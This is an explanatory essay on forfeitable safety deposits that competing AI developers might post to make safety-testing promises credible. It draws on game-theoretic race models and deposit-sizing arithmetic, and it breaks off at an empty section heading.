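# Voluntary, forfeitable safety deposits among competing AI developers

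## What a forfeitable safety deposit is and what problem it addresses

A forfeitable safety deposit is money or another asset that an AI developer hands to a third party and gets back only if it keeps a stated safety promise. Economists have studied such pledges since the 1950s, mostly in bargaining, employment and trade. Among AI developers, the deposit's narrow purpose would be to let competing companies make safety promises that their rivals have reason to believe, without waiting for a law that compels them.

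Two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, each have a new model almost ready, and each promises the other to finish a two-month safety test before release. If both test, each earns $60 million. If both skip the test, they release at the same time, accidents and wary customers reduce sales, and each earns $30 million. If only one skips it, that company reaches the market first and earns $80 million, while the company that kept its promise earns $10 million.

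| | Birch tests | Birch skips |
|---|---|---|
| Alder tests | Alder 60, Birch 60 | Alder 10, Birch 80 |
| Alder skips | Alder 80, Birch 10 | Alder 30, Birch 30 |

If Alder expects Birch to test, it earns $80 million by skipping and $60 million by testing. If Alder expects Birch to skip, it earns $30 million by skipping and $10 million by testing. In both cases Alder earns $20 million more by skipping, which is the gain from violation. Birch faces the same sums, so both skip, and each earns half of what it would have earned if both had tested. Game theorists call this outcome a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own. Mutual testing is not an equilibrium, because either company could earn $20 million more by skipping.

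The economist Thomas Schelling described a game with this structure in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). He concluded that if the players act at the same time, both must be able to make enforceable promises. If they act in turn, one such promise is enough. The player who can make it does so, and the other then moves first.

### Why a sincere promise may not be believed

Alder's managers may be sincere when they promise to test. Before Birch decides, the promise is useful to Alder because it may persuade Birch to test. But Birch can work out on the first day that once it has started its own two months of testing, Alder will gain nothing more from the promise, and keeping it will cost Alder $20 million.

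The technical name for Birch's reasoning is subgame perfection, which means that a threat or promise is credible only if carrying it out would be rational when the time comes. Schelling gives the example of a driver who vows to bump any car that does not give way. The threat fails the test because once the other car has failed to give way, a collision only damages both. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply the same criterion to states, asking how the United States could reassure its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They acknowledge that in practice an adversary may believe a commitment that fails the strict test. They also point out that decision-makers may leave or change their aims, so a credible promise from today's leadership is little evidence of what next year's leadership will do. This difficulty carries over easily to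 companies.

Birch also cannot tell what Alder's managers believe. Private information is what one party knows about itself and the others do not. *Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub, 2009) gives the example of a newly hired professional who knows whether he expects a better offer elsewhere, while his employer can at best estimate the odds. An AI developer likewise knows how dangerous it thinks haste is. If Alder's managers truly expect that skipping the test would end in a ruinous accident, they do not expect to gain $20 million by skipping it, and they would test without any promise. But a developer with no such fear can make the same promise, since it costs nothing, so others may not believe even a company that would certainly have complied.

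### The four parts of a deposit

In Schelling's best-known illustration, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000, and the seller knows both figures. Just saying he won't pay more than $16,000 won't persuade the seller. But the buyer can make an enforceable, recorded bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000, the house would then cost him $22,000 in total, which is more than he thinks it is worth, so the seller can see that he would walk away.

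A safety deposit has the same four parts. The promise states what the deposit's owner will or will not do. The asset is large enough that losing it would hurt the owner. The holder is a third party that keeps the asset and returns or withholds it. The trigger is the observable event or finding that causes forfeiture. In the house sale, the trigger is the recorded price. For Alder, it might be a release date that falls before an outside tester has signed its report.

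The trigger for forfeiture limits what a deposit can secure. Schelling points out that the parties often cannot see whether a promise has been kept, so they have to base their bargain on something they can observe, even if it is not what they care about. An employer who cannot see a salesman's effort, for example, pays a commission on sales instead. Similarly, a deposit can secure a promise to "complete this test before release" far more easily than a promise to "build a safe system".

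One advantage of a deposit over the buyer's bet is that the asset changes hands at the start. Schelling notes that a contractor may be unable to strike a bargain if he has no assets to pay damages when he loses a suit. A holder who already has the money doesn't have to collect it from a developer that has gone bankrupt, or from one that has just won the race and can afford years of litigation.

He also saw how such an arrangement can fail. In his example, the seller could find the third party and offer him a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. Betting with many people, or using an institution whose business depends on a reputation for never renegotiating, would make such a deal more expensive. With a safety deposit, the party most likely to ask the holder for a release is the depositor itself, when skipping the test starts to look attractive.

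### What the deposit changes, and for whom

Suppose Alder places $25 million with a holder that detects every violation. This example ignores the interest Alder loses in the meantime. If Birch tests, Alder now earns $60 million by testing and $55 million by skipping. If Birch skips, Alder earns $10 million by testing and $5 million by skipping. Testing is now the better choice either way, so Alder's promise to test satisfies subgame perfection.

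Raub sets out the general result for the Trust Game, in which one player decides whether to trust a second, who then decides whether to honour that trust or profit by abusing it. A rational second player would abuse the trust, so a rational first player withholds it. Raub then lets the second player post a "hostage", meaning any pledge of value that he loses if he abuses trust. If the hostage is worth more to him than the gain from abuse, there is an equilibrium in which he voluntarily posts it, the first player trusts him and he honours the trust.

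That last part depends on something the race between Alder and Birch lacks. In the Trust Game, the first player will trust only if she sees a hostage, so the second player gains by posting one. Birch has no such reason to reward Alder for posting a deposit. With Alder's $25 million in place, Birch can be confident that Alder will test, but Birch still earns $80 million by skipping and only $60 million by testing. If Birch skips, Alder earns $10 million, compared with $30 million had neither posted. If only Birch posts a deposit, Alder collects the $80 million. On these figures, choosing whether to post an unconditional deposit repeats the original dilemma one step earlier, so much depends on whether a deposit can be made to bind only when rivals post one too.

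### Fines, taxes, insurance, reputation and sunk expense

Several familiar arrangements also attach a cost to unsafe conduct. They differ from a deposit in who pays, when, and on what condition.

| Arrangement | Who pays | When | On what condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety deposit | A developer that volunteers | In advance, with the asset returned later | It loses the asset only if it breaks its promise |
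| Fine | Any firm that the law covers | After a violation | An authority establishes a breach of the law |
| Tax | Every firm that carries on the taxed activity | As the activity goes on | The activity itself, with no wrongdoing needed |
| Liability insurance | The developer pays premiums; the insurer pays for covered harm | Premiums in advance, compensation after the harm | The developer is liable for harm that the policy covers |
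| Reputation | The developer, in lost trust and business | After others learn of the breach | Others notice, and care |
| Sunk expense | The developer | At the outset | None; the money is gone either way |

Fines can apply to firms that never agreed to them. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, object that sanctioning all risk-taking also suppresses it where the danger is low and speed benefits society, and that regulators can seldom tell in advance when this is the case. In their model of an AI race, developers may pledge to be safe, and only those who break their pledge are sanctioned. Of these works, this is the closest to a safety deposit among AI developers, though the sanction slows the violator's development and nobody holds any money.

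A tax sets a price on conduct, and a firm that pays it may continue without doing anything wrong. A deposit can become a price too, if a firm would gain more by breaking its promise than it would forfeit. If a violation were worth $40 million to Alder, it could break its promise, lose its $25 million deposit and still be $15 million better off.

Liability insurance pays on the developer's behalf after an accident, whereas a deposit makes a bad outcome more expensive for the developer. The legal scholars Robert Cooter and Ariel Porat used the term "anti-insurance" for contracts in which a promisor agrees to pay a third party if things go wrong. *Compensating Commitments* (Abramowicz and Ayres, 2010) extends the idea beyond contracts and points out that the right to receive a forfeiture has a market value. In its example, a dieter has a 10 percent chance of losing thirty pounds in a year, or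 a 40 percent chance with $10,000 at stake. The stake is a costly bet because he will probably still fail, but he can sell the right to any forfeited money in advance. A buyer should pay close to $6,000 for a 60 percent chance of $10,000. The dieter still loses $10,000 if he fails, so his incentive is as strong as before, but the commitment is much cheaper to enter. A developer that feared missing its safety promise through honest misfortune could in principle do the same, though this would create an investor who profits when the promise fails.

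The mechanism most like a deposit is reputation. Patell and Guest class public promises among the signals that "tie hands", meaning that the cost falls only on someone who breaks the commitment. A deposit works the same way, but puts an asset at risk instead of a reputation. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, note that reputation works only with accurate monitoring and patient players. Raub adds the "golden opportunity", a case where the gain from cheating is so large that the loss of future dealings cannot deter it. A developer that expects to win an AI race and take most of the market has such an opportunity just before release, and may not need its rivals' good opinion afterwards.

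Sunk expense is the easiest of these to mistake for a deposit, because in both cases the developer parts with money early. Suppose that Alder spends $25 million on a safety laboratory. If Birch tests, Alder is left with $35 million if it also tests and $55 million if it skips, so skipping still leaves it $20 million better off. Birch may learn something about Alder's beliefs from the laboratory, and the laboratory may make the test better, but Alder is just as tempted to skip testing.

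### Where the idea comes from

Schelling's main interest was in getting the better of an opponent. His house buyer limits his own options in order to pay less, and the seller loses what the buyer gains. Later in the same essay, he turned to promises that leave both sides better off. He remarked that the right to be sued, a privilege of corporations, is really the power to make a promise, because nobody lends to a borrower whom no court can reach. Where the law offers no such power, people have to improvise, and he mentions that in an earlier age they exchanged hostages.

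Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers*, then applied related reasoning to public officials, asking what wages would deter law enforcers from taking bribes. With monitoring and high enough pay, staying honest is worth more to an official than the bribe, and the government can recover the expense by charging an entrance fee for the job. An official who pays the fee is much like a depositor, since he earns the money back by staying honest.

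Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, brought hostages into the study of trade. He distinguished credible threats, which belong to conflict and rivalry, from credible commitments, in which partners safeguard a relationship through reciprocal acts, and he thought the study of commitments was more fundamental. A safety deposit among AI developers doesn't fit neatly into that division, because competitors would be using a device meant for trading partners. Abramowicz and Ayers describe a closer case, mutual commitment bonds, in which two or more parties each enter into a bond with an outsider because each wants the others to restrain themselves.

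### Two questions about AI developers

Would competing developers post deposits large enough to bind them? And would posting a deposit reveal which developers intend to comply?

The answers can differ. If every developer posts $25 million and then runs its tests, the deposits have constrained them all, but an observer has learned nothing about who would have been careful anyway. If only the developers who already fear an accident post deposits, the deposits have screened the field and the observer knows whom to trust, but nobody has behaved differently. Raub, following Williamson, distinguishes these two effects of a hostage and shows that the same model can produce either pattern, depending on what posting costs each kind of player.

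Developers have already made promises that a deposit could back. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed developers' published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. According to the review, the policies commit developers to test whether their models are approaching dangerous capabilities, to protect model weights (the files that contain a trained model) from theft, and to add safeguards before deployment. They also set conditions for halting development if those measures fall short. One web search in late 2026 found no AI developer that had deposited money or any other asset to back such a promise, but a single search is weak evidence and would not reveal a private arrangement.

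## The AI race as a game, and what voluntary commitments change in it

The table for Alder and Birch is based on the assumption that skipping a safety test benefits a developer. Whether it does depends on how much time it saves, how often it leads to disaster and how much the winner gains. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) used these quantities to model an AI race. Han and colleagues later used the model to study what changes when developers can bind themselves to act safely.

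### The race and its payoffs

Two developers are racing to build an AI system that would dominate some market. Building it takes W steps of work. In each round, a developer either follows safety precautions or ignores them. A safe developer pays a cost c and advances one step. An unsafe developer avoids that cost and advances s steps, with s greater than 1. The developers' existing products earn a combined income b per round, which they divide in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish wins a prize B, and if they finish together they split it. A developer that has ignored precautions in every round suffers a disaster with probability p_r, in which case it loses everything it has earned.

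Han and colleagues set b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5, W = 100 and B = 10,000, in arbitrary units. With a disaster probability of 0.6, an unsafe developer has a 0.4 chance of keeping its earnings, and the payoffs are as follows.

| A developer's play | Income per round from existing products | Average payoff per round, with prize and disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Safe against safe | b/2 − c = 1 | B/(2W) + 1 = 51 |
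| Safe against unsafe | b/(s + 1) − c = 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe against safe | sb/(s + 1) = 2.4 | 0.4 × (sB/W + 2.4) = 60.96 |
| Unsafe against unsafe | b/2 = 2 | 0.4 × (sB/(2W) + 2) = 30.8 |

Two safe developers finish together after 100 rounds and each get 5,000 from the prize. That is 50 per round, or 51 with their other income. If one cuts corners, it finishes alone after W/s rounds, about 67, and the whole prize is worth 150 per round to it. With its other income of 2.4, and after allowing for the risk of disaster, it earns 60.96 per round, while its safe rival gets 0.6 and no prize. As with Alder and Birch, each developer therefore earns more by cutting corners whatever its rival does, yet both earn less if both cut corners than if both are safe.

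This result depends on averaging payoffs per round. A safe developer with a safe rival earns 51 per round for 100 rounds, or 5,100 in total. One that cheats a safe rival expects to earn more per round, 60.96, but finishes in 67 rounds, so its expected total is only about 4,060. Averaging per round makes sense if the developer can go straight on to another race of the same kind. For a single race to lasting dominance, total earnings seem the better measure, and by that measure cheating a safe rival earns more than staying safe only if the disaster probability is below about 0.5. The choice of measure also affects how large a deposit would have to be.

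### When there is a dilemma

The prize is so much larger than b and c that we can ignore them when comparing outcomes. Two safe developers then earn B/(2W) each per round. Two unsafe developers reach the prize s times as fast but have only a 1 − p_r chance of keeping their winnings, so each earns (1 − p_r)sB/(2W). The safe pair earns more if (1 − p_r)s < 1, or equivalently if p_r > 1 − 1/s. With s = 1.5, that threshold is about 0.33.

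Han and colleagues use a criterion called risk dominance to find out which behaviour would spread. A choice is risk-dominant if it earns more on average against a rival who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Safe play earns B/(2W) against a safe rival and almost nothing against an unsafe one. Unsafe play earns (1 − p_r)sB/W against a safe rival and half that against an unsafe one. Safe play is therefore risk-dominant if 3s(1 − p_r) < 1, which means p_r > 1 − 1/(3s), or about 0.78.

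These two boundaries create three regions:

- **Low danger (p_r below 0.33).** Each developer prefers haste, and the pair also earns more if both hurry.
- **Dilemma (p_r from 0.33 to 0.78).** The pair would earn more if both were safe, but haste spreads.
- **High danger (p_r above 0.78).** The pair earns more if both are safe, and safe play spreads without any help.

A larger speed advantage moves the boundaries up. If cutting corners tripled a developer's speed, the dilemma would run from 0.67 to 0.89.

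The dilemma also changes within its region. With s = 1.5 and a disaster probability below about 0.67, a developer gains by being unsafe even when its rival is certain to be safe. Above that, it does better by being safe too, provided it can be sure its rival will be. At 0.7, for example, a developer with a safe rival earns 51 per round by being safe and 45.7 by being unsafe, but a safe developer with an unsafe rival earns only 0.6. A commitment there only needs to reassure the rival that the developer will be safe. Some need for reassurance remains even in the high-danger region. At 0.9, a developer with an unsafe rival earns 7.7 by being unsafe and 0.6 by being safe, so two developers who expect each other to be unsafe could both choose to be unsafe.

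### Punishing all haste

An obvious remedy is to penalise any developer that cuts corners. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a penalty in which safe developers can slow down a rival that was unsafe in the previous round. In practice, this might mean reporting misconduct to the authorities or the press, or refusing to collaborate. The punisher also loses some speed. Plain retaliation had already failed to make the race any safer in this model. A developer using that strategy starts out safe and then copies its rival's last move, which sustains cooperation in many other repeated games.

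Punishment made developers safer in the dilemma region. But when it was effective and put little burden on the punisher, it also made developers rush less in the low-danger region, where rushing would have earned both of them more. Rewarding safe developers with extra speed avoided this problem in several scenarios, though someone has to provide the reward.

A regulator would need to know the disaster probability and the speed advantage in advance to punish haste only where it does harm. Han and colleagues trace this difficulty to the "double-bind" problem described by David Collingridge, a writer on the control of technology: people cannot predict what a technology will do until it is in use, and by then they may be unable to control it.

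### Punishing only those who promised

In the commitment model, two developers can agree before the race to be safe in every round. The agreement takes effect only if both accept, and each pays a fee per round for joining. Han and colleagues compare five strategies.

| Strategy | Offers to commit? | Conduct in the race |
|---|---|---|
| Safe member | Yes | Safe if the commitment takes effect, otherwise unsafe; never punishes |
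| Punishing member | Yes | The same, but punishes a partner that breaks the commitment |
| Cheat | Yes | Always unsafe |
| Open racer | No | Always unsafe |
| Safe loner | No | Always safe |

Under peer punishment, the wronged partner gives up some of its own speed to slow the cheat down. Under institutional punishment, an organisation outside the race, such as the European Union or the United Nations, slows the cheat without slowing the partner, so no racer has to do the punishing. Open racers are not punished in either version because they made no promise.

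Han and colleagues model a population of 100 developers who meet in pairs and tend to copy whoever earns more, rather than working out their best strategy. Now and then, a developer tries a strategy at random. If this happens rarely, a new strategy usually dies out or takes over before another appears, so the whole population follows a single strategy most of the time. The researchers then calculate what share of the time the population spends on each strategy in the long run.

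Without commitments, peer punishment goes wrong in one of two ways. If a punisher loses 0.3 of its own speed to reduce the offender's by 1, safe play becomes common in much of the low-danger region, where it only holds developers back. If the punisher loses as much speed as the offender, unsafe play persists in much of the dilemma region.

With commitments, open racers dominate the low-danger region. Punishing members dominate the lower part of the dilemma region, and safe loners dominate the rest of that region and the high-danger region. Developers therefore mostly do what is best for the pair in all three regions, though less reliably when punishment is inefficient.

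The payoffs explain why the commitment catches on in one region and dies out in another. In a population of punishing members and open racers, leaving aside the cost of joining, two punishing members are safe with each other and earn 51 each. In any other pairing both developers race, because a punishing member won't stay safe for a partner that refuses to commit. An open racer therefore can't take advantage of a cautious partner. At a disaster probability of 0.6, racing earns 30.8, so punishing members do better and others copy them. At 0.2, racing earns 61.6, so open racers do better and the commitment falls out of use. Nobody has to measure the danger in advance for this to happen.

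That last protection depends on the members refusing to be safe alone. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which members stay safe whatever the other developer does, and report similar safety outcomes with a slightly different mix of strategies.

Cheats are harder to deal with because they do get a cautious partner. An unsafe developer moves at a speed of 1.5 if it isn't punished. If punishment slows the cheat much more than the punisher, the cheat drops to 0.5 and the honest partner who punishes it drops to 0.7, so the honest partner wins the race. If it slows both equally, the cheat still moves at 0.5 but the punisher stops, and some cheats survive. Han and colleagues suggest damaging the cheat's public reputation instead.

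Institutional punishment gave similar results. When the institution cut a cheat's speed by only 0.5, to that of an honest developer, there was less unwanted caution without commitments, but outcomes improved less in the dilemma region.

### From lost speed to lost money

A developer that is slowed down as a penalty for cheating can lose the race, so the penalty grows with the value of winning. A deposit stays the same size however valuable the prize becomes. But slowing a developer down only works while the race is still on, whereas the holder of a deposit can still keep the money if a violation is discovered after the release.

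The model also makes enforcement look easier than it would be, because it assumes that a partner or institution sees every violation and never accuses an honest developer. Han and colleagues think ordinary legal contracts could secure compliance with their scheme. They contrast it with the Windfall Clause, a proposal for AI developers to promise a large part of any extreme profits to society, which they say would need substantial new legal machinery. But to enforce a contract for safe conduct, a court would need observable evidence of a violation, and the model assumes that everyone can see whether a developer is acting safely.

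Modeling only two developers also matters, because if one refuses, there is no agreement and both race. Among five developers, four might be willing and would have to decide whether to go ahead without the fifth. Han and colleagues expect larger races to lead to the same broad conclusions, but leave commitments among more than two developers to future work. The assumption that strategies spread by imitation also fits frontier AI poorly, since a few companies may run the decisive race only once and have no earlier winners to copy.

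A more basic objection to the claim that voluntary commitments produce the best outcome in every region is that the payoffs include only the developers' earnings. At a disaster probability of 0.3, haste counts as socially desirable in the model, even though a disaster could greatly harm people who had no share in the prize. If their losses were included, the low-danger region would shrink, and leaving open racers alone would be much harder to defend.

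### When a disaster hits every developer

In these models, a disaster ruins the careless developer but doesn't affect its rival's earnings. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead assumes that a catastrophe would hurt every firm. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. More firms make the race faster and more dangerous. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though building AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained in an article from her policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that a firm dropping out would suffer the catastrophe anyway, so it may as well compete and hope to win.

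Bueno de Mesquita suggested that AI companies may call for regulation out of self-interest, since rules that bind them all would relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. According to the same article, even without such rules, if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down as well, and all of them may be better off. This would give Alder a reason to post a deposit that Birch does not match, although Alder had no reason to do so under the figures in the original table.

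Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can also make firms wait too long, because each hopes to learn from its rivals' experiments. A deposit against premature release would not reduce this delay.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show more exactly when restraint can last. Two firms choose how fast to develop and can change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate g, which is slower than a firm's top speed of 1. Whenever the leading firm's technology gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous it is to race:

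- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium of the kind they mainly study has level firms keeping pace with safety for good.
- From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and unrestrained racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries lie at 0.5 and 1. Between them, two level firms would both earn more if both paced, but neither can bring that about by slowing down on its own. In one example with a hazard of 0.9, a leader that slows until its rival catches up, while the rival races throughout, earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. This loss of only about 1.5 percent is enough to keep both firms racing.

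A voluntary commitment is most useful in this middle range. At lower hazards, level firms would earn more if both raced, so they have no reason to sign. The middle range is (1 − g)β wide, so it exists only because one firm's progress harms the other firm. This range matches the dilemma region in Han and colleagues' model, where the pair prefers safety but each developer fears being left behind.

The only penalty in Fudenberg and Koh's model is that the other firm starts racing too. That threat weakens if firms can hide their newest systems until they deploy them. In the middle range, pacing survives only if the delay before deployment is short enough, because a longer delay lets a firm that cheats build a larger lead before its rival can react. A deposit whose trigger depends on released models would have the same weakness.

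Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is more pessimistic about one-sided restraint. Gan calculates how much an extra month of delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept it. Delay under a common rule postpones everyone's profits but doesn't change anyone's chance of winning, so the required reduction is just the monthly discount rate, r. For one of N racing labs, it is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where π is the prize's share of the industry's final value and κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning. N multiplies r because each lab counts only one Nth of the danger that its own haste creates. With three labs, r = 0.25 percent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the required reduction is 0.25 percent under a common rule and about 8.3 percent in a race.

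In Gan's main scenario, three racing labs go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule would extend this to 69 months and cut the risk to 6 percent. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals cut the share of their computing power used for capability research from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. This drop is 27 percent of the one from a common rule. The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the comparison between the cases deserves more weight than the percentages. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25 percent, a common rule reduces it by 21 percentage points rather than 69.

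Gan also finds that rivals do not always slow down in response to a small act of restraint. With three equally matched labs, they slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each surviving lab keeps whether or not it wins, and speed up if it is worth less. So whether competitors respond to caution with caution of their own, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues predict, depends on how the market divides its rewards. A pledge alone by all the labs to keep to the common pace would not hold, because each would gain by speeding up again, and a deposit would have to outweigh that gain.

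What the labs promise also matters. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls and outside audits. It is voluntary, carries no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of development. Gan examined what would happen if such audits led every lab to raise the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5 to 25 percent. The labs would respond by raising the share spent on capability research from 50 to 75 percent, and the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent. With the same safety spending and a common limit on research, the risk would fall to 4.1 percent. A deposit that secured only a promise to spend more on safety would leave the labs just as free to speed up.

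## How large the deposit must be

Alder's $25 million deposit outweighed its $20 million gain from skipping the test because the holder detected every violation. If the holder caught only half of them, skipping the test would cost Alder an average of $12.5 million, less than it would gain. The deposit must therefore be larger when monitoring is weaker. But a larger deposit costs an honest developer more, and at some size the developer will refuse to post it.

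### The smallest deposit that deters

A developer posts a deposit D and would gain G by breaking its promise. The holder keeps the deposit with probability q if the developer breaks its promise, and mistakenly keeps it with probability f if the developer complies.

Suppose a developer forfeits its deposit D with probability f if it complies and probability q if it violates, and that a violation gains it G. On average, a compliant developer loses fD, while a violator gains G − qD. Complying is more profitable if G − qD is less than −fD. When q is greater than f, this means that D must exceed G/(q − f).

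Cheating raises a developer's risk of forfeiture by q − f, and only this increase deters cheating. If the holder kept the deposits of honest and dishonest developers equally often, no deposit would give a developer a reason to comply. Patell and Guest derive a simpler version of the condition for a state that places assets in escrow with a third party. They assume that the state forfeits the assets if and only if it breaks its promise, so the assets only have to match what the state would gain by breaking it.

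The formula also assumes that a developer cares only about its average result. If its managers dread a large loss, a smaller deposit would be enough to keep them honest, though they would also worry more about losing it by mistake.

### The largest deposit a developer would post

A deposit is expensive to finance even if the developer gets it all back. Let k be the financing cost per dollar for the whole time the holder has the deposit, minus any interest it earns. Let V be what a developer gains from being in the arrangement and complying, compared with having no arrangement. The developer joins if V exceeds kD + fD, so the deposit D must be below V/(k + f).

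V depends heavily on what rivals do. If Alder tests alone, it loses $20 million, so V is negative and Alder would not accept a deposit of any size. If the arrangement also gets Birch to test, Alder earns $60 million instead of $30 million, so V is $30 million. With q = 0.5, f = 0.05 and k = 0.1, any deposit between about $44 million and $200 million would then be large enough to deter Alder and small enough for it to accept.

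*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a generalist AI developer and a specialist that adapts the generalist's technology. Regulation can act as a commitment device that leaves both better off, and together they would pay up to their combined gain for it. The condition is stricter for rivals in a race, because each must gain individually unless one compensates the other.

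V can also come from outside the race. In *Resourced Authority* (2026), companies that deploy AI agents post a bond and lose it if an agent causes verified harm. In return, their liability is capped at the bond if the agent stayed within its authorised limits. A similar cap might persuade an AI developer to post a deposit that its rivals didn't match. But it would probably require a change in the law, and would leave victims without compensation for any harm beyond the deposit.

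### When the window closes

A workable deposit exists only if the smallest deposit that deters is below the largest one worth posting, which requires V to exceed G(k + f)/(q − f).

Suppose a violation is worth $1 billion to a developer, the holder catches half of all violations, 5 percent of compliant developers lose their deposits by mistake, and financing costs 10 percent of the deposit. The deposit must then exceed about $2.222 billion to deter violations. Financing and mistakes together cost a compliant developer an average of 15 percent of the deposit, so the arrangement must be worth at least $333 million to it.

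If V is $500 million, there is some room between the limits, but a single change can remove it.

| Case, in millions of dollars | Deposit must exceed | Deposit must be below | Does a workable deposit exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 2,222 | 3,333 | Yes |
| Financing cost rises to 20 percent | 2,222 | 2,000 | No |
| Mistaken forfeiture rises to 10 percent | 2,500 | 2,500 | No |
| Detection falls to 25 percent | 5,000 | 3,333 | No |

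Mistakes raise the minimum deposit and lower the maximum. Because there is a maximum, a bigger deposit can't always make up for poor monitoring. If the holder caught only one violation in ten, the deposit would have to exceed $20,000 million, and V would have to be at least $3,000 million, three times the gain from cheating.

Abramowicz and Ayres's proposal to sell the right to a forfeiture could widen the window. An investor who expected the developer to comply should pay about 5 percent of the deposit for the right to receive it after a mistaken forfeiture. That payment would cover the developer's expected loss from mistakes and reduce the minimum V from $333 million to about $222 million.

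### The deposit in the race model

Han and colleagues do not calculate a monetary deposit, but their payoffs make such a calculation possible, and the figures below are new.

At a disaster probability of 0.6, a developer with a compliant rival earns 60.96 per round by cutting corners and 51 by being safe, a gain of 9.96 per round from violation. The violator finishes in about 67 rounds, so if forfeiture is certain, the deposit must exceed 9.96 × 66.7, or about 664, which is 6.6 percent of the prize of 10,000. If the holder catches only half of all violations, the minimum doubles to about 1,328, or 13.3 percent of the prize. These figures leave out mistaken forfeitures. A developer whose rival had made no commitment would need a larger deposit, because it could then lose the race by being safe.

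The result is very sensitive to the danger. It also depends on whether developers race repeatedly or only once.

| Disaster probability | Minimum deposit with repeated races | Minimum deposit with a single race |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 3,204 (32% of prize) | 1,504 (15%) |
| 0.40 | 2,696 (27%) | 996 (10%) |
| 0.50 | 1,680 (17%) | None needed |
| 0.60 | 664 (6.6%) | None needed |
| 0.65 | 156 (1.6%) | None needed |

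The required deposit depends on the developer's own estimate of the probability of disaster. The higher that estimate, the smaller the deposit, because the developer's fear of a disaster already provides much of the deterrence. A company that estimated the probability at 0.4 would need a deposit four times as large as one that estimated it at 0.6, so a uniform deposit set for the cautious company would not restrain the optimistic one.

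Developers in this model would be willing to pay the financing cost, though they might not be able to raise the money. Each earns 51 per round when both are safe and 30.8 when both race, so mutual safety is worth about 2,020 to each over a 100-round race. Financing a deposit of 1,328 at 10 percent would cost about 133.

With the same payoffs, a fine collected afterwards would have to be about 1,660 to deter violations as well as a deposit of 664. A disaster wipes out a violator's earnings, so an authority could collect the fine only in the 40 percent of cases without a disaster.

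Gan's model, which links a head start to the chance of winning the prize, allows a rough check. In its main scenario, a lab a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with one third if all three are level. By the same formula, a two-month lead is worth about 3.4 percent of the prize and a four-month lead about 7 percent, before allowing for the added danger. Gan chose the strength of this effect to reproduce an assumed pace of development, so it is not an independent measurement. Still, the results suggest that securing one two-month test takes a much smaller deposit than securing safe conduct throughout a race.

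### What this would mean for Anthropic and OpenAI

Company valuations can give a rough sense of the sums involved. Anthropic's initial public offering in November 2026 valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*. Without stock options and similar claims, the value was about $1.1 trillion. Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported on December 1 that OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

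The next table treats each company's valuation as the prize for winning the race. It is an illustration, not an estimate of what either company should post, because a valuation includes business that doesn't depend on winning and is already discounted for the chance of losing.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation | $1.5 trillion | $1.25 trillion |
| Deposit at 6.6 percent | About $100 billion | About $83 billion |
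| Deposit if the holder catches half of violations | About $200 billion | About $166 billion |
| Revenue, for comparison | $81 billion a year, at October's rate | $35 billion forecast for 2026 |

Even the smaller deposit would exceed a year of Anthropic's revenue at its October rate. It would also take up most of the $107.3 billion the company raised in its stock-market debut and an accompanying private share sale. finanzen.at's *OpenAI-Aktie* (2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI had more than $100 billion in liquid funds at the end of September. The smaller deposit would use up most of that, while OpenAI was making an operating loss of about $13.5 billion a quarter.

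A narrower promise would require a smaller deposit. Based on figures from Gan's model, a two-month lead in a race for $1.5 trillion is worth about $51 billion, and a one-week lead about $6 billion. But if the promise covers several tests, a developer that forfeits its deposit by skipping the first has no deposit left to lose if it skips the others. The deposit must therefore at least equal the combined gain from skipping all the remaining tests, unless the developer has to replace it after each forfeiture.

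### Limited cash, borrowing and bankruptcy

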